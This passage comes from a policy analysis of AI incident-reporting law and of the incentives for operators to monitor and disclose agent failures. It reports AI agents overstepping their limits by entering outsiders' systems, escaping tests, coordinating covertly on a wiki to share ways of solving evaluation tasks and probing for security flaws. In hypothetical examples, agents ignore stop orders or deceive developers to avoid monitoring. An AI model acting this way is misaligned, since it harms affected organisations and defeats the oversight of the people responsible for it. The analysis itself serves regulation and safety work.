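| CIRCIA, a US law of 2022 | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident | CISA, 72 hours from reasonable belief | Subpoena, then court action | No, awaiting the final rule |
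| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that run highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | NIST and NSA, with no fixed deadline | None | Voluntary |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher one is normally the limit.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. They are loss of control that injures someone, deception of the developer, tampering with or stealing a model's weights if this leads to death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

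Every frontier developer has to report, but the state can seek a penalty only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the maximum was once $10 million, and legislators also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The remaining duty is light, since a developer gives only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and can amend the report later.

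New York's law sets a much shorter deadline, but its reporting trigger is so similar that it will mainly lead to faster reports of the same rare events.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

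The 2026 Omnibus postponed Article 26 along with the other duties for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it also covers only high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that the Omnibus also delayed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73 has no systems to cover, even if a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026.

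The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Spain's AI supervisor has issued a guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes as a procedural framework.

The delay does not apply to Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. According to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, the Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025.

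### OpenAI's report to the Commission

On 7 September 2026, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had sent a report about agents that hijacked a German website. He did not disclose when the report had arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

The website was DseWiki, a collaborative site for programmers. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used it as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. The agents shared ways of solving evaluation tasks, so they were apparently being tested, not used commercially. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wikis this way but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

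Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary for a training company, argues that the case does not obviously meet the Act's definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to call a dormant wiki full of agents' notes serious harm to property. That seems right, although some agents also probed the site for security flaws, so OpenAI may have had the Code's cybersecurity category in mind. Hennis suggests that reporting was easier because, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI used, and without the date of the report, outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to file it.

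Companies have also told the Commission about incidents less formally. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before announcing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office later decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

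It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test, a question raised by the investigation that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act plainly excludes development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replies that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

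Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, since an agent that escapes by accident has not been offered to anyone. But the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. It would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, if customers were already using it in July. The official's reading has a practical advantage, because an outsider suffers the same damage whether the agent came from a test or a product. That reading would also make the duty depend on where the agent happened to go.

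Neither the Commission nor California appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California must produce anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Its reporting thresholds are high enough that the first total could be zero, even though developers disclosed dozens of incidents in 2026.

### When does the clock start?

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows how much the starting point of a reporting deadline matters. It isn't clear that any law gave OpenAI 15 days to report the breach, but the dates involved can illustrate three ways of setting such a deadline.

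| A 15-day clock starts at | Deadline | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| The breach, 19 June | 4 July | Nothing, for another 39 days |
| Discovery, by 12 August | 27 August | That its agent had entered the portal |
| The end of its checks, about 10 September | 25 September | Enough to have already told Services Australia |

If the reporting deadline were counted from the event, OpenAI would be in breach before it knew there was anything to report. If it were counted from discovery, the notice would have come two weeks earlier. If it were counted from the end of the company's investigation, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline.

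Most of the laws therefore count the reporting period from discovery or awareness. Article 73 also requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident, and in any case within 15 days of awareness, even if it is still investigating. The 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware, so if the deployer takes ten days to tell the provider, the provider may have only five days left to report.

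The Code's reporting periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI became aware of this on 20 July, so a five-day period would have ended on 25 July.

People inside one company can also disagree about when it became "aware". OpenAI's on-call staff investigated suspicious agents on 27 June, but its leaders learned what the behaviour meant weeks later. European data protection authorities count an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain of a breach, which leaves time for a short check. To avoid the dispute, a company could count from when an employee first had enough information to raise the alarm.

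None of these deadlines penalises slow detection. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, whether discovery took an hour or eight months. The four items California requires in a report include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Unless the state also asks for the discovery date, it can't calculate how long detection took or check that the developer met the deadline.

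### One intrusion, three companies

Suppose Wexcombe's agent is looking for cheaper hinges and, without being told to, enters a supplier's server and copies 400 price lists and product drawings. The files contain no personal data, nobody is hurt, and the server keeps working. Suppose also that all the companies operate in the EU, that the model's developer is large enough for the American laws and has signed the Code, and that the rules due in 2027 already apply.

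| Rule | Model's developer | Wexcombe, the operator | Supplier, the affected company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty, since nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion | No duty | No duty |
| Articles 73 and 26(5) | No duty, since buying hinges is not a high-risk use | No duty | No duty |
| Article 55 | Probably none, since the harm to property is not serious | No duty | No duty |
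| Code of Practice | Arguably a report within five days, if the breach is "serious" | No duty | No duty |
| GDPR | No duty | No duty | None, once it has checked the files |
| NIS2 | No duty | None, since its own service was unaffected | Probably none, since hinge makers are not a listed sector |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary report | Should tell the supplier; voluntary report to the agencies | Should receive the timeline and transcripts |

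The firm that built and hosts the agent has no duty here either, apart from whatever its contract with Wexcombe requires.

This is a clear failure of control, since an agent broke into another company's server and took its files, but no statute in the table clearly requires anyone to report it. SB 53 counts both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its user's control as forms of catastrophic risk, but only when the harm is greater than a break-in at a hinge supplier could cause.

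Changing one fact at a time shows what the thresholds depend on.

| Change to the facts | Duty that may arise |
|---|---|
| The files include customers' bank details | The supplier reports to the data protection authority within 72 hours |
| The server controls a power grid, and the grid fails | The grid company reports under NIS2, and the model's developer within two days under the Code |
| The intrusion starts a machine that injures a worker | The developer reports under SB 53 within 15 days, if this counts as loss of control |
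| The agent deceives the model's developer to avoid its monitoring | The developer reports under SB 53, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| The agent ignores Wexcombe's stop orders for a month | None, unless the longer breach becomes "serious" under the Code |

In the last row, Wexcombe has lost far more control than in the original case, but the legal position hardly changes. It would also change little if the agent deceived only Wexcombe, because SB 53 refers to deception of the frontier developer. Although its agent did the damage, Wexcombe does not acquire a clear duty to report in any of the five variations.

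The conclusion is weaker for companies that have signed the Code, since its cybersecurity category could cover the original intrusion. OpenAI's report on DseWiki also shows that a developer may report a case that is probably below the legal threshold. But a supplier that has just lost 400 files shouldn't have to depend on the Code or on voluntary reporting.

The American agencies' voluntary practices fit this case best. They cover organisations whose systems an agent only passed through to reach another system. National Law Review says reports to the agencies should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not only on the compromised system. It predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignores them might have to justify that in court. But the agencies wrote them mainly for laboratories. By Parnes's count, about half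 of the incidents that four laboratories disclosed reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

### Developers have the duty, deployers have the evidence

Wexcombe would know that its agent had ignored a stop order, but SB 53 does not require it to report the incident or tell the model's developer. The developer's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen.

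There are still good reasons to put the duty on developers, because they are few, they can compare reports from thousands of customers, and only they can change the model. If every furniture maker reported separately, they might describe the same fault in fifty different ways. But this argument holds only if customers tell developers what they know. Article 26(5) will require them to do so for high-risk systems, but not for an agent that buys timber.

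Contracts could cover the rest. They should require Wexcombe and the hosting firm to report problems to each other, because the hosting firm may notice a problem first. A small customer has little power to negotiate such terms, so a standard clause would probably help it more than general advice to read the contract.

California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, subject to the same high threshold as developers. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

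### Near misses

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires anyone to report a near miss. Hennis counts three places where near misses matter in the Code, including one that requires a developer to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable. However, the developer doesn't have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

Requiring a report of every blocked attempt could swamp the authorities, but requiring reports of confirmed access to outsiders' systems is much less likely to do so. One report for each of the roughly 100 organisations that OpenAI has informed, spread over a year, would be about two a week.

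For less serious events, developers may only need to report totals. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Legislators could require that summary to include the number of near misses and which control stopped each one. Officials could then notice a sudden rise and ask about it without reading thousands of individual reports.

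The Vanguard USA describes a narrower Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. With more federal duties, companies could have to file several reports about one event. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion piece about CIRCIA, argues that a company should be able to file once with CISA and have the government pass the report on. The same arrangement would suit an agent's intrusion, which can be a cyber incident for the affected company and a control incident for the operator.

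### Incidents with several systems

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft Article 73 guidelines for assuming a single system and a single failure. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. Another is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. They want the guidelines to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems.

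The Act covers serious incidents that a system causes "indirectly", so it is less rigid than this criticism of its guidelines might suggest. Draft guidelines on classification also treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Both points help when one company has assembled the agents. DseWiki involved thousands of agents but only one developer, so it was still clear who should report.

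Reporting is harder when the agents belong to unrelated companies. Suppose five furniture makers' agents react to one another's bids for oak, and each company overpays by £8,000. Every agent stayed within its permissions, so no operator has a control incident, and each sees only its own loss. Even if the losses were far larger, each developer could reasonably doubt that its own system caused them, and the duty to report immediately depends on a probable causal link.

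Adding a sentence to the guidelines would therefore solve only part of the problem. After the Flash Crash, US regulators could reconstruct the trading because exchanges had recorded the orders. In the oak case, the merchant or an online marketplace is the closest equivalent to an exchange, since it sees all five bids. It would make sense to require large marketplaces to report unusual interactions between agents, but they would need a way to distinguish these from ordinary competition, which can also push up prices quickly.

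### A threshold based on control

An operator can set a better threshold itself without waiting for legislators. The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity, and Wexcombe could base its scale on facts it can establish within hours, before it knows the cause or the cost.

| What Wexcombe knows | Whom it tells | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A control blocked an action outside the agent's scope | Its own incident log, and the hosting firm if it happens again | Within a week |
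| The agent exceeded its scope, but only in Wexcombe's own systems | The hosting firm | Next working day |
| The agent kept acting after a stop order, or interfered with its monitoring | The hosting firm, which tells the model's developer | Immediately |
| The agent entered or changed an outsider's system | The outsider and the hosting firm, then any authority that accepts voluntary reports | The same day |

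If two rows apply, Wexcombe should make both sets of calls. It should also check the legal deadlines, because a data breach has its own 72-hour limit whatever the score.

The scale will produce some unnecessary calls. A supplier may have made the files public on purpose, as seems to have happened with some of the Australian material OpenAI's agents downloaded. Wexcombe can reduce the nuisance by giving the supplier the time of access, the account used and the names of the files, and by saying what it hasn't yet confirmed.

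## Do reporting rules bring incidents to light or teach operators not to look?

Wexcombe can tell a supplier about an intrusion only if it knows the intrusion happened. Reporting rules therefore influence both whether the company discloses the incidents it has found and whether it looks for others. These effects can conflict. A heavy fine for hiding incidents, for example, gives Wexcombe a reason to report what it finds but may also discourage it from looking.

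### Disclosing a known incident

Suppose Wexcombe learns that its agent copied a supplier's price lists. Telling the supplier would cost about £10,000 in legal fees, compensation and lost goodwill. If Wexcombe says nothing and the copying is discovered anyway, it pays the same £10,000 plus a £40,000 penalty for concealment.

Call the cost of disclosure D, the penalty for concealment F, and the chance of exposure p. Disclosure costs D for certain, while concealment costs p × (D + F) on average. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when:

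p > D ÷ (D + F)

In this case the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A purely self-interested company would disclose if it thought the chance of exposure was higher than that. Doubling the penalty to £80,000 would lower the threshold to about 11%.

Hugging Face was already investigating when OpenAI contacted it, so exposure was likely. Exposure was much less likely in the Medicare case because Services Australia had noticed nothing. A company that followed the formula might have kept quiet, but OpenAI disclosed the breach. It may have expected a much larger penalty, feared that an employee would talk, or thought that Australia had a right to know, a motive the formula leaves out.

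*Optimal Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses how an authority can encourage offenders to come forward. An offender with a 20% chance of a £50,000 fine will pay £10,000 on average. If the authority sets the fine for people who report themselves slightly below £10,000, offenders have a reason to report. Breaking the rule still costs them about as much as before, and the authority saves the expense of finding them. It still has to look for offenders who don't report, because people who expect never to be caught gain nothing from the lower fine.

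The authority also controls only part of the cost. The rest comes from legal fees, lost customers and press coverage. If £2,000 of Wexcombe's £10,000 is a fine, waiving it for companies that report lowers the threshold only from 20% to 16%. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that offenders know what they have done, but operators often don't know.

### Looking for incidents nobody has noticed

Suppose Wexcombe's agent causes one incident a year that Wexcombe won't notice unless it monitors the agent. Monitoring costs £2,000 and always finds the incident. Without monitoring, there is a 5% chance that an outsider exposes it. Wexcombe would then pay the usual £10,000 but no penalty for concealment, because it didn't know about the incident.

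| Wexcombe's choice | Average yearly cost if the concealment penalty is £40,000 | Average yearly cost if it is £400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look | £500 | £500 |
| Look, and conceal what it finds | £4,500 | £22,500 |
| Look, and disclose what it finds | £12,000 | £12,000 |

With the smaller penalty, a company that finds an incident would rather conceal it. The larger penalty makes disclosing a known incident cheaper than concealing it. But not looking for incidents is still far cheaper than looking, and the larger penalty raises the minimum cost of looking from £4,500 to £12,000.

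Monitoring also lets Wexcombe stop the agent before it does more damage, an important benefit that the table leaves out. If that saved the company £15,000 a year, monitoring would be worthwhile under either penalty. Operators are therefore most tempted not to look when the damage falls on outsiders. Wexcombe has a strong reason to look for payments to unknown suppliers, but much less reason to check whether the agent is visiting other companies' servers.

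In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) raised a similar problem about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explained in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that when a company is liable no matter how careful it was, monitoring lowers its penalties by discouraging some misconduct but raises them by uncovering the misconduct that still happens. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by monitoring less.

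Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no salary or savings to lose. Monitoring employees works partly because they fear getting caught, but monitoring an agent helps only if the operator stops or corrects it. Monitoring either one carries the same risk of uncovering expensive incidents.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend setting a high penalty by default and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. For harm of £100,000 and a 25% chance of detection, the reduced penalty would be £400,000, so that the company pays for the harm on average.

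Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied firms that avoid checking for pollution because they fear regulators will use the results against them. They show that tying fines to how hard a firm investigated can correct the incentives both to test and to comply. Regulators could apply this to AI by asking how many trajectories an operator searched and whether its monitor caught planted test events. Regulators would have to examine the search itself, since an operator could easily design one that finds nothing.

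Some operators search for incidents even when no rule requires it. OpenAI describes using AI models to read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, to check whether the chatbot had done something wrong. It reads only conversations that users' settings allow. Such searches can reveal problems nobody suspected, but a company could stop them without outsiders noticing if the findings became too damaging to it.

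### Leniency for polluters

US states tried several of these ideas on companies that audited their own pollution. Some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported, and some gave them "privilege", which keeps audit documents out of court. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it by weakening companies' reasons to prevent pollution.

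The US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for self-reported violations since 1995. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared those violations with the ones the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported cases were typically less serious and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A leniency scheme for AI could have the same result, producing many reports of minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and few of serious ones, such as an agent breaking into a server.

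These studies are still better evidence than anything available for AI. Researchers were able to compare pollution across states with different laws, but nobody has an independent measure of how often AI agents exceed their limits.

### Limited immunity in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided a similar crash, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

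NASA removes the reporter's identity before sharing a report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided the pilot:

- reported to NASA within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- had no violation on record from the previous five years;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident.

NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The number shows that people are willing to use the system, but it doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary.

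The immunity is valuable to pilots because a controller or a radar recording may reveal the mistake anyway. An operator whose agent leaves no visible damage has much less to gain from it. Pilots also usually know when they have made a mistake, whereas an operator may have to search millions of records to find one. The FAA protects individuals, while most proposals for AI concern companies. The closest equivalent to the pilot is the engineer who misconfigured a test. A law could protect that engineer from punishment if they reported the mistake promptly, while the company remained liable for the damage.

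Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries. They found that few systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for different designs. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Pilots are rarely blamed for these collisions, so reporting rates for embarrassing mistakes are probably lower.

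### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early written reports to the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the dragging, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency.

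The published penalties for the incomplete reporting were fairly small:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors, after Cruise admitted filing a false report | $500,000 |
| California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| **Total** | **about $2.1 million** |

The damage to the business was much greater. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless taxis nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, although cost and competition also influenced that decision.

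Concealing the dragging made no financial sense. There was a video, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The firm found that staff tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that they did not describe the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. A company with these problems may not respond to a carefully calculated fine.

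The case is good evidence that authorities will punish incomplete disclosure, but it doesn't show whether companies look for hidden incidents, because nobody had to search for this crash. The case also depended on a permit that the state could suspend, whereas a laboratory that tests an agent on its own computers generally needs none.

### Notification of data breaches

Data breach notification laws took effect at different times in different US states, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare states with and without them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. This estimate doesn't show whether the laws led companies to look for breaches more or less. It also may not carry over to AI agents, because people who learn of a breach can cancel a bank card themselves,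 whereas an organisation whose systems an agent has entered may need the operator's help to find out what happened.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* that a company's share price fell by about 0.7% when it disclosed an attack itself. When the company withheld the attack and outsiders revealed it, the price fell by about 3.6% in the month of discovery. If these were the full losses from disclosing and from being found out, a company would lose less by disclosing whenever the chance of exposure exceeded 19%. But they estimate that managers disclosed only when investors already thought an attack was about 40% likely.

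The managers may have been sensible, though, because companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks. Disclosing a severe attack would probably have cost more than 0.7%, which would raise the threshold. The study also covers listed companies. An unlisted AI developer has no share price to fall, although its investors and customers may still react.

### The case for penalties and publicity

Immunity is attractive because the operator often holds information that nobody else can obtain. Penalties can also be largest for the operators that search best. Suppose two laboratories each have 20 incidents caused by their agents, and the fine is £10,000 per reported incident. The careful laboratory finds and reports 18 and pays £180,000, while the careless one finds and reports two and pays £20,000.

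But a supplier whose files an agent has copied gains little from a confidential report to a government agency. It needs to know what happened, and it may deserve compensation, since otherwise it has to pay for the damage itself.

Penalties also affect how many agents a company runs. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company considers the full cost of its activity only if it must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If Wexcombe could escape liability by installing a good monitor, it might run twenty agents when five would be sensible, and leave its suppliers to deal with any harm the monitor failed to stop.

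Public disclosure helps people who never dealt with the operator. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Customers can compare vendors, and researchers can check a company's explanation, as the four who studied DseWiki did. A confidential reporting system would have made all of this harder.

On balance, the evidence supports limited leniency for inadvertent incidents that an operator finds and reports promptly, but not exempting operators from compensating victims or from penalties for concealment.

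### Which remedies make operators look?

| Remedy | Effect on disclosing known incidents | Effect on looking for unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | Makes disclosure cheaper | Helps most if a company has to monitor properly to qualify |
| Confidentiality | Reduces embarrassment | Makes findings less expensive |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes exposure more likely | Little, and a company may restrict who can look |
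| Mandatory monitoring | None directly | Makes deliberate ignorance an offence |
| Outside audit | May uncover concealed incidents | Can show that monitoring is missing or inadequate |

Confidentiality suits near misses, where no outsider needs to act. When an agent has entered another organisation's system, the operator should tell that organisation even if the public report leaves out both names.

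Whistleblower protection can change an operator's choice even if it makes each employee only slightly more likely to speak. Suppose 20 employees know about an incident and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, just below the 20% threshold in the first example. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells rises to about 33%, and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice for the operator.

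California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An AI agent's break-in at a hinge supplier would probably be neither, although general employment law might protect someone who reported it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, but employees who go to a journalist because they think it wrongly dismissed a concern risk being disciplined.

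*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends whistleblower protection and "safe harbours", which protect outside researchers who evaluate AI systems. Safe harbours could help with unknown incidents as well as known ones, because the researchers do some of the looking themselves.

Of the five remedies, only mandatory monitoring directly requires the operator to look for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard monitoring requirements a significant gap and propose guidelines to fill it. Simply requiring operators to own a monitor would be too easy to satisfy, so the rule should also cover whether the monitor catches test events and whether anyone responds.

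Outside audits make such a duty much easier to enforce. In the earlier table, looking and disclosing costs Wexcombe £11,500 a year more than not looking. If the authorities discover the lack of monitoring only when an outsider exposes an incident, which happens 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed £230,000 to change Wexcombe's decision (11,500 ÷ 0.05). If auditors check one company in four every year, a penalty of just over £46,000 is enough (11,500 ÷ 0.25). Auditors can also spot a missing or broken monitor more easily than an incident the company missed.

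The best arrangement is therefore probably to require operators to monitor their systems, audit that monitoring at random, reduce penalties for incidents that operators find and report, and impose full penalties for concealment. For a company of Wexcombe's size, the hosting firm would have to do most of the monitoring, and auditors could cover hundreds of customers by checking one hosting firm.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

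The most detailed disclosure policy of 2026 came after the incident it responded to had become public. On 4 September, researchers published findings about the agents on DseWiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

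On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
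| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases where OpenAI may need to notify third parties | No fixed timetable |

The attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases most likely to affect an outsider therefore have no publication deadline. Publishing a weakness before the affected organisation has fixed it could invite more attacks, which is a good reason to delay a public report but not a private warning to the organisation. OpenAI could set a deadline of a day or two for the private warning and leave the public report without one. The Medicare breach took 29 days to be reported to Services Australia, which suggests that such a deadline is necessary.

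The targets are still a considerable improvement for simpler cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for the reported incidents, including 9 August, 9 July and 25 May. OpenAI published them 38, 69 and 114 days later. In one incident, a model could not cite its own calculation about the size of lakes, so it uploaded the file to the internet and cited the upload. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025, about seven months before OpenAI discovered it. The new targets would have shortened the time between discovery and publication, but not the seven months before discovery.

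OpenAI concedes that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and that it often waited until it could report several incidents together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, but the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Outsiders cannot see the cases they reject. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing how many cases employees flagged and how many it decided not to disclose.

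OpenAI also warns that the six reports don't indicate how often models misbehave. For the same reason, a drop in reports next year wouldn't by itself show that models were misbehaving less. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, which would make it easier to compare one year with another.

### The official investigations

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. The inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department invites anyone with information to come forward, which may make it harder for companies to conceal similar incidents.

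Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. It also reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without outside oversight. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, including OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes regulators' inquiries as increasing.

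Another developer could conclude from OpenAI's experience that disclosure brings trouble. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI had disclosed unexpected activity on US government websites the week before the subpoena. OpenAI had found that activity through its own review. A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to begin a similar review, because investigators could demand the results.

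However, California was already investigating by then. Axios reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have avoided attention by staying silent. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to giving California the information and was continuing its review.

Australia's response, by contrast, may discourage other companies from looking for breaches if they notice only that OpenAI reported one nobody else had seen and ended up before a parliamentary inquiry. If they also notice that the criticism there was mainly about OpenAI's delay in reporting, they may report sooner.

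### Why the events of 2026 cannot settle the question

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may have made it easier for them to come forward, since a company attracts less attention when it isn't the only one with bad news. In the first example, if D fell from £10,000 to £5,000 and the penalty stayed the same, the disclosure threshold would fall from 20% to about 11%. Alternatively, the companies may have thought exposure had become more likely because journalists and researchers were now looking. Or they may have started checking their records after learning what agents could do.

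All these explanations predict more disclosures. Over the same period, the EU gained the power in August to fine providers of general-purpose models, laboratories started new reviews, and public concern grew. These changes affected every similar group of developers, so we can't compare the disclosing companies with an unaffected group. California's investigation cannot have prompted the large reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies had begun them before it opened.

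A harmful effect would be even harder to see. Published incidents would eventually fall if official investigations discouraged companies from looking, but they would also fall if agents became safer. To tell the difference, outsiders need to know how much each company searched. If a laboratory searches 100 million transcripts one year and publishes ten incidents, then searches 20 million the next year and publishes five, the published total halves but the rate rises from one incident in 10 million transcripts to one in 4 million.
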